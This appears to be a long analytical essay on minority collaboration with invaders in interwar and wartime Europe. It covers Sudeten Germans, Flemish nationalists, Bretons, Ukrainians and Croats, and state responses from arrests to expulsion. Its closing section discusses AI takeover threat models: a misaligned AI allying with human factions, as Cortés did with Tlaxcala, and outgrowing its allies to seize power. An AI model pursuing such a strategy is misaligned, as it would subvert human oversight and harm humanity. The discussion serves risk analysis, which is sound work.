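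The Sudeten volunteers belonged to the Freikorps, which Henlein formed in Germany from men who had crossed the border. It raided Czechoslovak frontier posts in the weeks before the Munich Agreement.

Outside the Sudetenland, none of these movements had enrolled more than about one person in a hundred when the Germans arrived. Even the Flemish National Union, which had seats in parliament, represented only a small share of Flemings.

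The largest figure for armed volunteers comes from Galicia, where perhaps one eligible man in eight applied to join the SS Galicia Division in 1943. This estimate counts only men of fighting age, about a fifth of most populations, because a share of the whole population would understate the response. The Germans had arrested the Ukrainian nationalist leader Stepan Bandera two years earlier. Some applicants wanted to avoid forced labour in Germany, and others wanted training for a future Ukrainian army, so their applications are poor evidence that they wanted Germany to rule Ukraine.

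### What a vote, a party card and a uniform measured

Votes are the easiest of these measures to misread. Tóth explains that voting in 1935 was compulsory for citizens over 21, with exceptions that included people who were over 70, ill or far from home, so a Sudeten German who disliked every party could not simply ignore the election. The ballot was also secret, so anyone afraid of Henlein's stewards could still vote against him without their knowing.

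About two-thirds of German voters chose Henlein's Sudeten German Party, and the Hungarian minority's two main parties had similar support among Hungarians. They also rejected the Czechoslovak constitution and wanted autonomy, and Tóth reports that the Hungarian government strongly supported their plan for an alliance with Slovak autonomists. In 1935 their joint list won 230,713 votes in Slovakia and 34,247 in Carpathian Ruthenia. Together these equalled 38 per cent of the country's 691,923 Hungarians, children included, and the Sudeten German Party's votes equalled 39 per cent of the country's Germans. The comparison is inexact because the joint list included a party of local Germans and attracted some of their votes.

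In Czechoslovakia's 1935 election, the country's Hungarians voted for their national list about as readily as its Germans voted for Henlein's, even though Hungary was too small to conquer Czechoslovakia. Many people in a divided country vote for their own group's party as a matter of course, so Henlein's result is weak evidence of how many of his voters would have helped an invader.

In June 1935 Henlein's party had 370,000 members, about three for every ten votes it had won that year. Smelser takes this as a sign that most of its voters did not feel strongly enough about Henlein to join him. By mid-1938 the party's membership was larger than its 1935 vote.

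Smelser seems to go too far in concluding that virtually every Sudeten German who could have joined the party had now done so, apart from convinced democrats and socialists and those too young or too old for politics. About 62 per cent of Czechoslovakia's inhabitants had the right to vote in 1935. If the proportion was the same among Germans, the party had enrolled about 64 per cent of its potential voters by the summer of 1938, or 73 per cent excluding Slovakia, where a separate party organised the Germans. At least a quarter of German adults, and perhaps more than a third, had still not joined. Many of them did vote for the party, which won the great majority of German votes in the local elections of May and June 1938.

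Neighbours and employers could also find out who had joined the party, but not who had voted for it. By 1938 Henlein's followers were threatening people who had not joined.

Membership figures also depend on whom a party wanted. Smelser explains that the Nazi party in Germany had fought other Germans for power and saw its members as an elite of "political soldiers", so it limited its numbers. Henlein's opponents were mostly Czechs, and he wanted to show Prague that all Germans stood together, so his party accepted almost anyone. The OUN and the Ustaša were conspiracies whose members took an oath and risked prison or death. If the OUN could have recruited openly, as Henlein did, it would surely have had more than 20,000 members, though nobody can say how many more.

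Enlistment is better evidence of willingness to serve Germany, because a volunteer risked his life and, if Germany lost, a trial for treason. But the 66 Bretons include everyone known to have passed through the unit. Botrel told Raynaudon-Kerzerho that one of them, Christian Guyonvarc'h, joined late, soon deserted and later told investigators everything in detail.

The number of men who serve also depends on how many the occupier will accept. The SS turned away many applicants in Galicia, so the size of the division reflects German policy more than Ukrainian opinion. In Brittany, by contrast, recruits were scarce. Two other auxiliary forces in the region drew their men mainly from around Paris. One was a German-run police unit in which Botrel is certain of only one Breton. The other was the Milice, Vichy's own paramilitary force, which as far as he knows operated in only one Breton department.

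### People with the same grievance who refused

Most people in each group joined neither the invader nor an armed resistance. They worked, looked for food and waited, as Kalyvas would expect of people living under whichever army controlled their village. Others felt the same grievance strongly but still opposed the invader, for reasons that differed from country to country.

The moderate Flemish nationalists, who were mostly Catholics, wanted Dutch-speaking schools, courts and army units as much as the radicals did. During the First World War their leaders, Frans van Cauwelaert and Alfons van de Perre, compared Flanders with Ireland. In 1917, in a weekly loyal to Belgium, Van Cauwelaert criticized Britain for breaking its promise of Irish self-government and called Ireland's situation in many respects "a mirror image of our Flemish situation" (quoted in Dalle Mulle). Breton militants later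 took Ireland as proof that a small nation should accept German weapons, but Van Cauwelaert used it to ask his own government for justice.

Moderate Flemish nationalists could be patient because the Flemings had more votes than the French speakers. When nationalists proposed separating Flanders from the rest of Belgium, Flemish Catholics answered that only a weak and oppressed minority would need to hide behind separation. The moderates also had a great deal to lose in Belgium, including careers of a kind that separatists did not have. Dalle Mulle finds moderates in all three of the country's traditional parties, and especially in the Catholic party and the Catholic trade union.

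The German Social Democrats in Czechoslovakia won about 300,000 votes in 1935, or roughly one German vote in six. Their voters lived in the same depressed industrial towns as Henlein's and had the same complaints about Czech officials. But Hitler had banned the Social Democratic party in Germany and sent its members to concentration camps, so a German takeover directly threatened the Social Democrats in Czechoslovakia. Smelser recounts that when Henlein's deputies took their seats in 1935, the Social Democrat Wenzel Jaksch shouted that they could now do what their voters had elected them to do and deliver the country to Hitler.

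After Munich the Gestapo arrested thousands of people from this group. Germany's power gave them a reason to stay loyal to Prague, which counts against the view that a strong backer draws a minority away from its state. A backer with an ideology will repel the members of the minority whom that ideology treats as enemies.

Class and belief also divided other German speakers. A small alliance of German splinter parties shared the Hungarian list and won 26,871 votes in Bohemia, Moravia and Silesia. According to Tóth, its one senator was Karl Kostka, the liberal mayor of Liberec (Reichenberg in German).

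Croats had the most direct experience of what an ally of Germany would do in power. At first, most of the communist-led Partisans in Croatia were Serbs fleeing or fighting the Ustaša. Croats joined in larger numbers in Dalmatia, which Pavelić had signed away to Italy, and by 1944 they made up the majority of the Partisans in Croatia. The communists promised to rebuild Yugoslavia as a federation in which Croatia would be a republic, so Croats with old complaints against Belgrade could seek self-government by fighting against Pavelić. After Italy's surrender in 1943, the Partisans also looked increasingly likely to win.

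Ukrainians who fought against Germany far outnumbered those who fought for it. When Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, Vasyl Mudry, the leader of the largest legal Ukrainian party, promised parliament that Ukrainians would do their duty. Most of the Ukrainian reservists Poland called up served. Several million Ukrainians later served in the Red Army.

Those millions are weaker evidence of loyalty than they seem, because the Soviet state conscripted its soldiers, shot deserters and, as it reconquered Ukraine in 1943 and 1944, drafted men from the villages it entered. Counting all of them as loyal would repeat the mistake of counting every party member in the Sudetenland as a supporter of Hitler. One reason most people never join an invader is that their own state usually reaches them first, through conscription. Conscription also explains why the people of Soviet Ukraine supplied one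 of the largest groups of soldiers to the Soviet government despite their terrible grievance against it.

Bretons who joined Charles de Gaulle's Free French in London did so by choice, because the legal French government had ordered its soldiers to stop fighting. Over a few days in late June 1940, about a week before Mordrel and his colleagues proclaimed their council at Pontivy, more than a hundred men sailed to England to join him from the Île de Sein, a tiny island off the western tip of Brittany. That is more than the Bezen Perrot is known to have recruited in its whole existence.

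Most of the islanders were fishermen, and nothing suggests that they were taking a position on Breton self-government. But some of the Free French did care about it, and in Britain they formed an association, Sao Breiz, which wanted a place for the Breton language and some regional powers within a liberated France. Like Van Cauwelaert, its members expected more from a government they had helped than from its enemy.

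### Whether minorities collaborated more than majorities

Collaboration was common among people who had no quarrel with their own state and did not want to free a minority from its rulers. General Milan Nedić led a collaborating government in occupied Serbia, although Serbs had dominated the Yugoslavia that Germany destroyed. Large numbers of Russians served the German army, and some fought under Andrei Vlasov, a captured Soviet general.

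The Netherlands is a good comparison for Flanders because the two share a language, but the Dutch had no separatist dispute on the Belgian scale. After the war, the Dutch authorities punished about 110,000 people, 1.2 per cent of the population, and the Belgian authorities about 80,000, slightly under 1 per cent. The Netherlands also supplied more volunteers to the Waffen-SS than any other country in western Europe. The two countries had different laws and different kinds of occupation, so a gap of a fifth of a percentage point means little. But if national grievance were the main source of collaborators, Belgium should have had many more than the Netherlands.

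Members of majorities could also collaborate for reasons unrelated to Germany. *Heroes and Villains* (Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues, 2021) used declassified French intelligence files on 95,314 people to study where collaborators came from. In 1916 the French army rotated its regiments, each raised from particular towns, through the battle of Verdun. Largely by chance, some served there while Pétain was in command, so the researchers could compare their home towns with others that had been similar before the war.

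Towns linked to Pétain in this way had 7 per cent more collaborators per head than comparable towns when he led the Vichy government. The difference was similar for people who joined fascist parties, served in the German forces, hunted Jews and members of the Resistance, or collaborated economically. The same towns had moved towards right-wing parties between the wars. Cagé and colleagues argue that veterans of Verdun, whom their neighbours regarded as heroes, made Pétain's authoritarian ideas respectable in their home towns.

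The effect is too small to explain most French collaboration, but its direction is notable. Pride in a French victory over Germany made people in these towns more likely to collaborate with Germany a generation later. Under Pétain, they could do so while obeying a French government and calling themselves patriots. A Breton separatist had to reject France first, which most of his neighbours would not do. Majority collaborators often had this advantage in countries where the occupier left a national administration in place. This makes comparisons of raw numbers unfair, and whether they favour or disfavour minorities depends on whether obeying such a government counts as collaboration.

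Belgium allows a closer test, since the same system of military courts tried Flemings and French speakers. Flanders had about twice as many political cases as Wallonia and about one and a half times the population, so its rate per head was roughly a third higher. Flanders also had far more cases of bearing arms on the German side than Wallonia and Brussels together. But Wallonia had more cases than Flanders of denouncing people to the Germans, and economic collaboration was more common in Wallonia and Brussels than in Flanders.

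Luc Huyse and Steven Dhondt wrote the main study of these trials, a book published in 1991. According to a 1992 review in the Flemish-Dutch journal Ons Erfdeel, they described collaboration as more political and ideological in Flanders and much crueller in the south.

A national movement thus seems to have affected how Belgians collaborated more than whether they did. The Flemish National Union could offer its followers a mayor's office or a place in a guard unit, and a cause that made either respectable. French speakers had Degrelle's movement, but it had no national grievance to draw on, and more of the offences in Wallonia were private. Flemings did collaborate more in the forms that matter most to an invader looking for allies, but even in these forms their rate was very low, one-third above that of French speakers.

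### What the trial records leave out

Conway's *Justice in Post-War Belgium* (1997) reports that prosecutors across Belgium opened files on 405,067 people, about one Belgian in twenty, and brought 57,254 of them to trial, about one Belgian in 145. The apparent size of Belgian collaboration therefore depends heavily on which number is used. By one estimate, about 5 per cent of Belgians took part in some form of resistance, in both halves of the country. That would make resisters about as numerous as suspects and about seven times as numerous as defendants.

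Many of the files began with popular suspicion. When the Germans left in September 1944, resistance groups and crowds seized people they believed had helped the enemy, including women who had been friendly with German soldiers. *Internment of suspects of collaboration in Belgium (1944-1946)*, a research summary for the Belgian science policy office (BELSPO), puts the number of people interned at up to 40,000, many of them captured by members of the resistance. People who had worn a uniform or marched with a party were easier to identify than manufacturers who had quietly filled German orders.

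The law added to this imbalance. Conway notes that the government did not define economic collaboration by decree until May 1945, eight months after the liberation, and then left the chief military prosecutor to interpret it. Belgians complained at the time that the courts punished minor figures and spared rich ones. If they were right, the records omit a larger share of economic collaboration, which was more common in Wallonia and Brussels, than of political and armed collaboration, which was more common in Flanders. The records would then make Flanders look more collaborationist than it was.

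Flemish nationalists described the trials of collaborators after the Second World War as revenge by French speakers who wanted to destroy the Flemish movement. Others in Belgium believed that the courts had been mild in Flanders and severe in the French-speaking areas. Koen Aerts examines the second claim in *The prosecution of collaboration after the Second World War* and argues that the results of the trials reflect how Belgium punished people more than what those people had done.

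Conway's evidence makes deliberate revenge by the government unlikely. The military judges were independent enough to quarrel openly with ministers. In August 1945 the prime minister, Achille Van Acker, accused them of dragging out the trials to keep the privileges of their posts. The judges threatened to resign together, and the minister of justice had to praise them in the Senate. Independent judges can still produce a biased record if the police and the public bring them one sort of suspect more often than another.

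French court sentences also need to be read with care. Botrel told Raynaudon-Kerzerho that courts automatically imposed the maximum penalty on members of the Bezen Perrot tried in their absence. Such a sentence may therefore reflect a man's absence more than his crimes, and he had the right to a new trial if he returned. Botrel also found that some files contained little evidence except that the accused had carried arms and worn a German uniform.

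Eupen-Malmedy, the German-speaking district that Belgium had gained in 1919, had by far the country's highest rate of legal proceedings for collaboration. They involved about one inhabitant in ten, counting children and the old. Germany had annexed the district in May 1940, made most of its people German citizens and conscripted its young men. Many inhabitants had welcomed this, but a Belgian prosecutor could not tell from a man's German army paybook whether he was one of them.

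## What states did about suspected minorities, and whether it worked

A government that expects an invasion has to guess which members of a minority would help the enemy before most of them have done anything. The Belgian prosecutors in Eupen-Malmedy had much the same problem, but with more evidence. A government can try to win the group over with concessions, or it can arrest, deport or expel people. Interwar governments tried all of these, and some changed their policy toward the same group within a few years.

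### Allies, enemies and borders

Harris Mylonas, in *The Politics of Nation-Building* (2013), argues that governments choose among these policies mainly for foreign policy reasons. His first example is the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire, whom Ottoman officials long considered the most loyal of the empire's religious communities, while Greeks, Serbs and Bulgarians rebelled. By the 1890s the state was persecuting the Armenians, and during the First World War it deported and massacred them as supposed agents of the enemy. Their religion and language had not changed, so cultural difference cannot explain the change in policy.

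Mylonas argues that a government's policy towards a group depends on whether the group has an outside backer, whether that backer is an ally or an enemy, and whether the government wants to change the international order, usually by gaining territory.

| Outside backer | Government content with its borders | Government that wants to change them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Assimilation | Assimilation |
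| Ally | Accommodation | Accommodation |
| Enemy | Assimilation, by settling members of the majority in the group's area | Exclusion |

Assimilation means making the group's members part of the majority nation, accommodation means letting them remain different and giving them some rights, and exclusion means physically removing them. A government content with its borders avoids exclusion because expelling a group that an enemy supports might start an unwanted war.

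Mylonas tested the theory on 90 groups in the Balkans after the First World War. Kendrick Kuo, who reviewed the book for E-IR, a website on international relations, reports that the theory predicted the wrong policy in 19 per cent of cases. That error rate is hard to judge without knowing how common assimilation was, because always guessing the most common policy might also have scored well.

The history of a single group is more persuasive. Serbia, and later Yugoslavia, excluded Albanians from 1878 to 1915, tried to assimilate them from 1918, briefly accommodated them around 1924, and then tried to assimilate them again until 1941. Kuo notes that the government also sent settlers to Macedonia, where most people were Orthodox Slavs, so religion and language did not decide policy there either.

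Kuo objects that the theory does not cover a group with both a friendly and a hostile backer, and that it treats a divided government as if one person were deciding. Kosík (2019), in *The Geopolitics of Repressions*, a bachelor's thesis from Charles University in Prague, makes a more serious criticism. Comparing groups at one moment cannot show whether the enemy's support or the ill-treatment came first, because a persecuted group may seek a foreign protector.

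The theory does not fit Czechoslovakia or Yugoslavia well. Czechoslovakia was content with its borders and faced a hostile Germany, yet it offered its German minority more concessions as the danger grew. Yugoslavia gave the Croats a self-governing province in 1939, although Italy had sheltered the Ustaša for years. Both governments made concessions because they were weak, and the theory's four predictions leave out the enemy's strength. The theory applies only to states ruled by one clearly defined national group, so it does not cover Belgium.

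### The fear of a fifth column

The phrase "fifth column" comes from the Spanish Civil War. In 1936 a nationalist general reportedly boasted that four columns were marching on Madrid and that a fifth was waiting inside the city. After Germany's quick victories in the spring of 1940, many people in western Europe believed traitors had made them possible.

France had worried about Alsace since recovering it from Germany. According to the Mémorial Alsace-Moselle, a museum of the region's history, the French government's attempts to abolish local arrangements on language, religion and social insurance helped the autonomist movement grow. In 1927 Karl Roos helped found its most radical party, which won 11.5 per cent of the vote in Lower Alsace the next year. The museum adds that Hitler's rise then clearly weakened separatism, so the movement was already shrinking when France took its harshest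 measures against it.

The police arrested Roos in February 1939 after finding compromising documents in autonomists' homes, according to *Alleged Plotting*, a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. A court convicted him of spying that October. *Convicted Spy Shot in France*, a report from Paris in the same archive dated 7 February 1940, said a firing squad had shot him at dawn. His guilt is still disputed. The title of a book by Bernard Wittmann, reviewed in the German regional journal Badische Heimat (2021), calls him "another Alsatian Dreyfus", after the Jewish officer whom France wrongly convicted of treason in 1894.

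After conquering Alsace, the Germans celebrated Roos as a martyr and named Strasbourg's main square after him. They also freed other autonomist leaders from French custody. In July 1940 several of them signed an appeal for Alsace to join Germany, though they may not have felt free to refuse. Few Alsatians followed them. At most 2,000 volunteered for the SS, and in August 1942 Germany began conscripting the region's men instead.

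Belgium had even less time to decide whom to trust. Between 10 and 15 May 1940, its police rounded up suspects on the orders of the chief military prosecutor, Walter Ganshof van der Meersch. They arrested Staf De Clercq, the leader of the Flemish National Union, but friendly members of parliament got him released. They could not free Joris Van Severen, who led a rival fascist movement called Verdinaso and had said that he detested Hitler's followers. The Belgians sent him to France with nearly eighty other prisoners, and their guards locked them under a bandstand in Abbeville.

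German aircraft bombed Abbeville on the night of 19 May, and the guards feared that the advancing Germans would free the prisoners. The next afternoon French soldiers killed 21 of them without trial before a lieutenant stopped the shooting. Four of the dead had worked for Germany, and two others belonged to parties that later collaborated. The rest included Jews, communists and a woman the police had arrested in place of her son-in-law. Van Severen was also among the dead. De Clercq, who had been meeting a German intelligence officer for months, was free, and two weeks later he offered Germany his party's services.

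### Soviet arrests of ethnic Germans

The Soviet Union had more than a million German citizens, most of them descended from settlers who arrived long before German unification. Kosík used them to test Mylonas's theory. The Soviet government had lost territory in 1918 and wanted to change the international order, so the theory predicts that it would turn to exclusion once Hitler made Germany an enemy in 1933. The theory also predicts that repression would ease after the two countries signed their pact in August 1939 and rise again when Germany invaded in June 1941.

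Kosík took records of arrests by the secret police from Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation, and counted them by year for 38 ethnic groups between 1921 and 1960. More than half of the records gave no ethnicity, so a statistical program inferred it from people's names. A second difficulty was that arrests of every group rose and fell with Stalin's campaigns. Kosík therefore built an artificial comparison group, a weighted average of other nationalities that matched the German figures before 1933. Greeks and Russians made up nearly two-thirds of it. The estimated effect in year $t$ is the gap between the two:

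$$\text{effect}_t = Y_{\text{German},t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{j,t}$$

$Y$ is the logarithm of the number of arrests plus one, and $w_j$ is the weight of group $j$.

From 1933 on, the police arrested 153,060 Germans, against 25,180 expected based on the comparison group. Most of the difference arose during and after the war. In 1933–39 they arrested 31,041, against about 14,500 expected. A second method shows no clear rise before 1939. Arrests began to climb that year, the year of the pact, when they should have fallen according to the theory. Kosík later summarised the thesis more boldly, writing that both methods showed an increase after 1933.

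To see whether chance could produce such gaps, Kosík repeated the calculation for every other group. The Germans' gap, adjusted for how well the method had fitted each group before 1933, was the largest of the 38 over the whole period but only the fourth largest for 1933–39. Kosík treats the second result as weak support for the theory. But the three groups with larger gaps were Finns, Poles and Japanese, who also had kin states that Moscow distrusted. In 1937 and 1938 the secret police arrested more than 320,000 people in operations against such minorities and executed about 250,000 of them. The targets included Greeks, which probably inflated the number of German arrests that Kosík's method treats as normal. The Soviet leadership seems to have feared foreign connections in general, not only German ones.

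Very few of these arrests can have been for helping the invader. When Kosík counted only people whom Russia later rehabilitated, which excluded anyone known to have joined the German army, the result hardly changed. *Transmitting Terror* (Mehmood, Prokhorskoy and Voth, 2026) found that propaganda made the police more active and less accurate. A rise of one standard deviation in radio signal strength went with about 40 per cent more arrests, and the additional repression fell disproportionately on the wrong people.

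The arrest figures don't include the largest measure, Stalin's deportation of about 430,000 Germans to Kazakhstan and Siberia in 1941. Deportation had been a routine tool of Soviet policy throughout the 1930s, as Neutatz (2012) points out in *Deportationen, Umsiedlungen und Verfolgungen von Nationalitäten unter Stalin und Hitler*, so the 1941 deportation was not simply a response to the invasion.

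Arrests of Germans stayed high for almost ten years after 1945, although a defeated and divided Germany threatened nobody. In the summer of 1945 Soviet officials in Estonia listed 370 Germans for deportation, 106 of them children, according to ERR News' *Deportation of Germans from Estonia*. Kosík infers that hostility towards Germans mattered more than strategy. The data cannot show whether that hostility came from Moscow or from local policemen.

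### Soldiers from repressed places

Stalin's government also needed the people it had terrorised to fight for it. Rozenas and colleagues linked the wartime records of almost 12 million Red Army soldiers to the number of people the secret police had arrested before the war within ten kilometres of each soldier's birthplace. Their main sample covers soldiers born in Russia, most of whom did not belong to a suspected minority.

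They expected repression to affect soldiers in two opposite ways. It makes people less willing to fight for the state and more afraid of what will happen if they refuse. In their model, a soldier with natural motivation $\omega$ chooses a level of effort $a$ to minimise

$$\bigl(a-(\omega-\alpha r)\bigr)^2+\delta r\,(a-\bar a)^2,$$

where $r$ is the repression around his home and $\bar a$ is the effort his officers demand. The first term is the discomfort of fighting harder or less hard than he wants to, and $\alpha$ measures how far repression has put him off. The second term is the punishment he expects, which depends on $\delta$ and applies only if he does less than his officers demand.

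Suppose that officers demand an effort of 10 and that $\alpha$, $\delta$ and $r$ all equal 1. With repression, a reluctant soldier who would otherwise have given 2 gives 5.5, and an enthusiastic one who would otherwise have given 14 gives 13. Repression should therefore reduce the number of both deserters and heroes.

Rozenas and colleagues tested this by comparing soldiers born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square. They also compared soldiers born on opposite sides of a regional border where one region's police had been much more zealous than the other's. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between soldiers from places with 32 arrests and soldiers from places with none.

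| Outcome | Average for all soldiers | Same square | Across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 | −3.1 |

All the differences go the way the model predicts, although the one for desertion and similar failings is only weakly significant.

Commanders might instead have sent distrusted men to die and refused them medals. Rozenas and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they found that soldiers from heavily repressed places were promoted as often as others and were no more likely to serve in the infantry. When they compared men serving in the same unit at the same time, the gaps in deaths and desertion remained, but the gap in medals almost vanished. The evidence that repression frightened soldiers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it discouraged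 them.

These men's deaths are therefore poor evidence that they supported Stalin. An order of August 1941 had threatened to arrest the families of soldiers who surrendered, and another in July 1942 set up units to stop retreating troops. The largest differences in both deaths and desertion appeared shortly after the second order. Someone who fights because the state can punish his family may stop when it no longer can, just as Ukrainian villagers withheld help from the partisans under German occupation. Fear is least useful to a government in territory it has just lost, where invaders do most of their recruiting.

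### Whether suspicion creates the disloyalty it fears

Critics of such measures argue that treating people as traitors turns them into traitors. Whether the measures backfire depends partly on how many people were disloyal to begin with. In a hypothetical minority of a million people, 1 per cent would help an invader. If the police catch 80 per cent of these and wrongly arrest 10 per cent of everyone else, they hold 8,000 real enemies and 99,000 harmless people. The state then has more enemies at large than before if every hundred wrongful arrests turn more than about eight friends or relatives against it.

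If 30 per cent would help the invader, the same police would catch 240,000 enemies and wrongly arrest 70,000 people. Each wrongful arrest would then have to create more than three new enemies to cancel the gain. Mass arrests are therefore most likely to backfire against small movements like those in Brittany or Flanders. They make more sense against a large movement like Henlein's, but by 1938 it had over a million members, far too many for the Czechoslovak police to lock up.

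Some evidence supports the critics. The Polish pacification of 1930 raised the standing of the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists, and Hendrik Elias recalled that years of being called German agents had made collaboration seem natural to Flemish nationalists. *The Legacy of State Repression on Contemporary Trust* (Cocic, Tabakis and Ten, 2021), a study of Soviet Russia, concludes that indiscriminate repression damages trust in the state for generations. But people respond to injustice differently. After the French army killed Van Severen, some of his followers collaborated with Germany and others joined the resistance.

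Provocation by the state less easily explains why the movements' leaders sided with Germany. De Clercq had turned to Germany before his arrest, the Ukrainian nationalists before the pacification, and the Breton leaders before the ban. The authorities were right to suspect these men, but they acted too late or against the wrong people.

The Soviet Germans show how hard it can be to tell whether a minority was already disloyal or was turned against the state by its treatment. The German army reached south-western Ukraine before the Soviet police could deport most of the Germans living there. Militias raised from their villages then murdered tens of thousands of Jews under SS command. These villagers had lived through collectivisation, famine and the arrests of 1937–38, so although Stalin's government could have taken the killings as proof that its fears were justified, nobody can know what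 the villagers would have done under a government that had left them alone.

### Trials, deportation and expulsion

After the war, governments could punish people for what they had done instead of acting on suspicion. Belgium executed 242 people for collaboration and other wartime crimes, including August Borms, the activist who had won a by-election from prison in 1928. Henlein had killed himself in American custody, but Czechoslovakia hanged his deputy, Karl Hermann Frank, in 1946.

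Belgium had also prosecuted Flemish collaborators after 1918, and the movement turned back to Germany within twenty years. After 1945 the trials again became a grievance. The People's Union, a Flemish nationalist party founded in 1954, demanded an amnesty and won about a tenth of the national vote in 1971, but it worked through parliament for a federal Belgium. The harsher trials after 1945 may have discouraged another alliance, but no foreign power was offering one any longer.

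In 1947 Poland's communist government forcibly moved about 140,000 Ukrainians out of the south-east and scattered them across the north and west, to deprive the Ukrainian Insurgent Army of food and information. The operation worked against the guerrillas, whose units in Poland collapsed within months, but it also punished many villagers who had never helped them.

Czechoslovakia went furthest, expelling its Sudeten Germans. Dönninghaus (2012) traces forced resettlement of this kind to the population exchange between Greece and Turkey after the First World War, which the League of Nations supervised. President Beneš spent much of the Second World War in London persuading the Allies to accept the removal of the Sudeten Germans. In the spring and summer of 1945, Czech soldiers and militias drove several hundred thousand across the border, often with great violence. The United States, Britain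 and the Soviet Union approved an "orderly and humane" transfer at Potsdam that August, and trains carried more than two million people out of the country in 1946. A commission of Czech and German historians later estimated that between 15,000 and 30,000 died, far fewer than the 200,000 or more in older German accounts.

A Czechoslovak decree of August 1945 stripped Germans of citizenship unless they could prove that they had stayed loyal and had either fought for the country's liberation or suffered under the Nazis. Many German Social Democrats could prove this, but most of them left anyway because their communities had gone. Mylonas's theory predicts that a state will exclude a minority if an enemy backs that minority and the state wants to recover lost land. Czechoslovakia met both conditions from 1938, but it expelled the Sudeten Germans after Germany's defeat, when they had lost the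 backer that made them dangerous.

Czechoslovakia's expulsion of the Sudeten Germans ensured that no one like Konrad Henlein could lead them against the state again, but Italy avoided a similar threat without expelling its German speakers. In 1939 Hitler and Mussolini made the German speakers of South Tyrol choose between staying in Italy and moving to Germany, and more than four in five chose Germany. Most had not moved when the war interrupted the scheme. Italy let them stay, and in 1946 it promised Austria that it would give South Tyrol's German speakers self-government. It was slow to keep this promise, and militants bombed pylons and public buildings until a more generous settlement in 1972 satisfied most people.

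In an essay for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, Mylonas argues that governments with secure borders have less reason to press minorities to assimilate. Italy's northern border was secure after 1945 because Austria could not take South Tyrol by force. The province also had fewer than a tenth as many German speakers as Czechoslovakia, so Italy was taking a much smaller risk.

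## Whether a misaligned AI could find human allies along existing divisions

Some writers on AI worry that a misaligned AI could gain power by helping one group of people against another. Nobody has observed such an alliance, so these writers argue from past conquests and from what an AI would stand to gain. They disagree about whether an AI would need human allies and whether people would serve it.

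### The conquistador argument

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) drew the parallel from three small European expeditions of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. Two years later, he made his final assault on its capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, found it in the middle of a civil war, and took its capital with the help of some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand men when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, and he too relied on local allies.

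Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico. The Spaniards and Portuguese also had experience with this kind of conquest, so they were better at judging whom to befriend and when they could get away with breaking their word. An AI with a similar edge might win without being stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo imagines a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't. He does not explain how the advisers take power, which is the hardest step.

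All three of Kokotajlo's cases are successes. He denies picking them for that reason, and points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez took about 300 men into Florida in 1528 and made enemies of the people he met. Only four of the party are known to have survived.

Mexico also differs from the wartime cases in how much the invader relied on local allies to do the fighting. Cortés could not have won without them, whereas Hitler could have conquered Belgium without help from Flemish nationalists. The conquistadors are therefore a closer parallel for a weak AI, and Nazi Germany for one that is already strong.

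### Disease and the order of events

Matthew Barnett, one of the readers whose criticism Kokotajlo acknowledged, objected that smallpox and other European diseases were the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war. Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, which Barnett attributes to Africans already having some immunity to these diseases.

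Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had no help from epidemics. He added that even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the Spaniards would still have faced odds of about a thousand to one instead of ten thousand to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo at first accepted a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading several histories of the period.

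Barnett is probably right that Kokotajlo gave disease too little space. But for the question of allies, the order of events matters more than the death toll. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala, his most important local partner, in September 1519, and smallpox reached central Mexico the following year, so disease cannot explain why the Tlaxcalans joined him. It may help to explain why they could not resist the Spaniards afterwards, since it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, but few of his own men.

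### Why the Tlaxcalans did not fear betrayal

Tlaxcala was an independent state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. After the victory, the Spaniards took control of the whole region, violating the treaties they had signed with their allies. Readers of Kokotajlo's essay discussed why the Tlaxcalans had not seen this coming. One suggested that the Spaniards were too few to look like a lasting danger. Kokotajlo thought this left a puzzle, because whatever made them impressive allies should also have made them frightening. Another reader proposed that each side was exploiting the other. The Tlaxcalans wanted Tenochtitlan destroyed and achieved that, but lost the struggle for power that followed.

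The Tlaxcalans' alliance with the Spaniards is much less puzzling if they were judging the Spaniards by their numbers in 1519. A few hundred men could tip a battle but not hold a country. The settlers and soldiers who came later made Spanish rule permanent, and nobody in Tlaxcala could have known how many would come. An AI could multiply far faster than a colony by running more copies of itself, so an ally who judged it by its present strength would be making the same mistake with less time to correct it.

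The bargain still brought Tlaxcala some benefits, since it kept its own council and some privileges under Spanish rule. Its leaders may have thought that even an unreliable partner was better than defeat by the Aztecs.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, discussed the example in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He considers it plausible that human factions, including governments, would do much of the work of subjugating humanity as each pursued its own advantage. A country that had fallen behind its rivals in AI, for example, might give a great deal for help in catching up.

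Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that a government that refused would have to worry that another would accept. Patel then gave an example that supported Shulman's point. For decades Lyndon Johnson persuaded segregationist politicians from the American South that he was their ally, and they helped him rise, but as president he signed the Civil Rights Act. The example shows that experienced politicians can misjudge a partner for years, though they had good reason to think they understood Johnson, because he came from their own party and region.

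### Whether an AI would need allies

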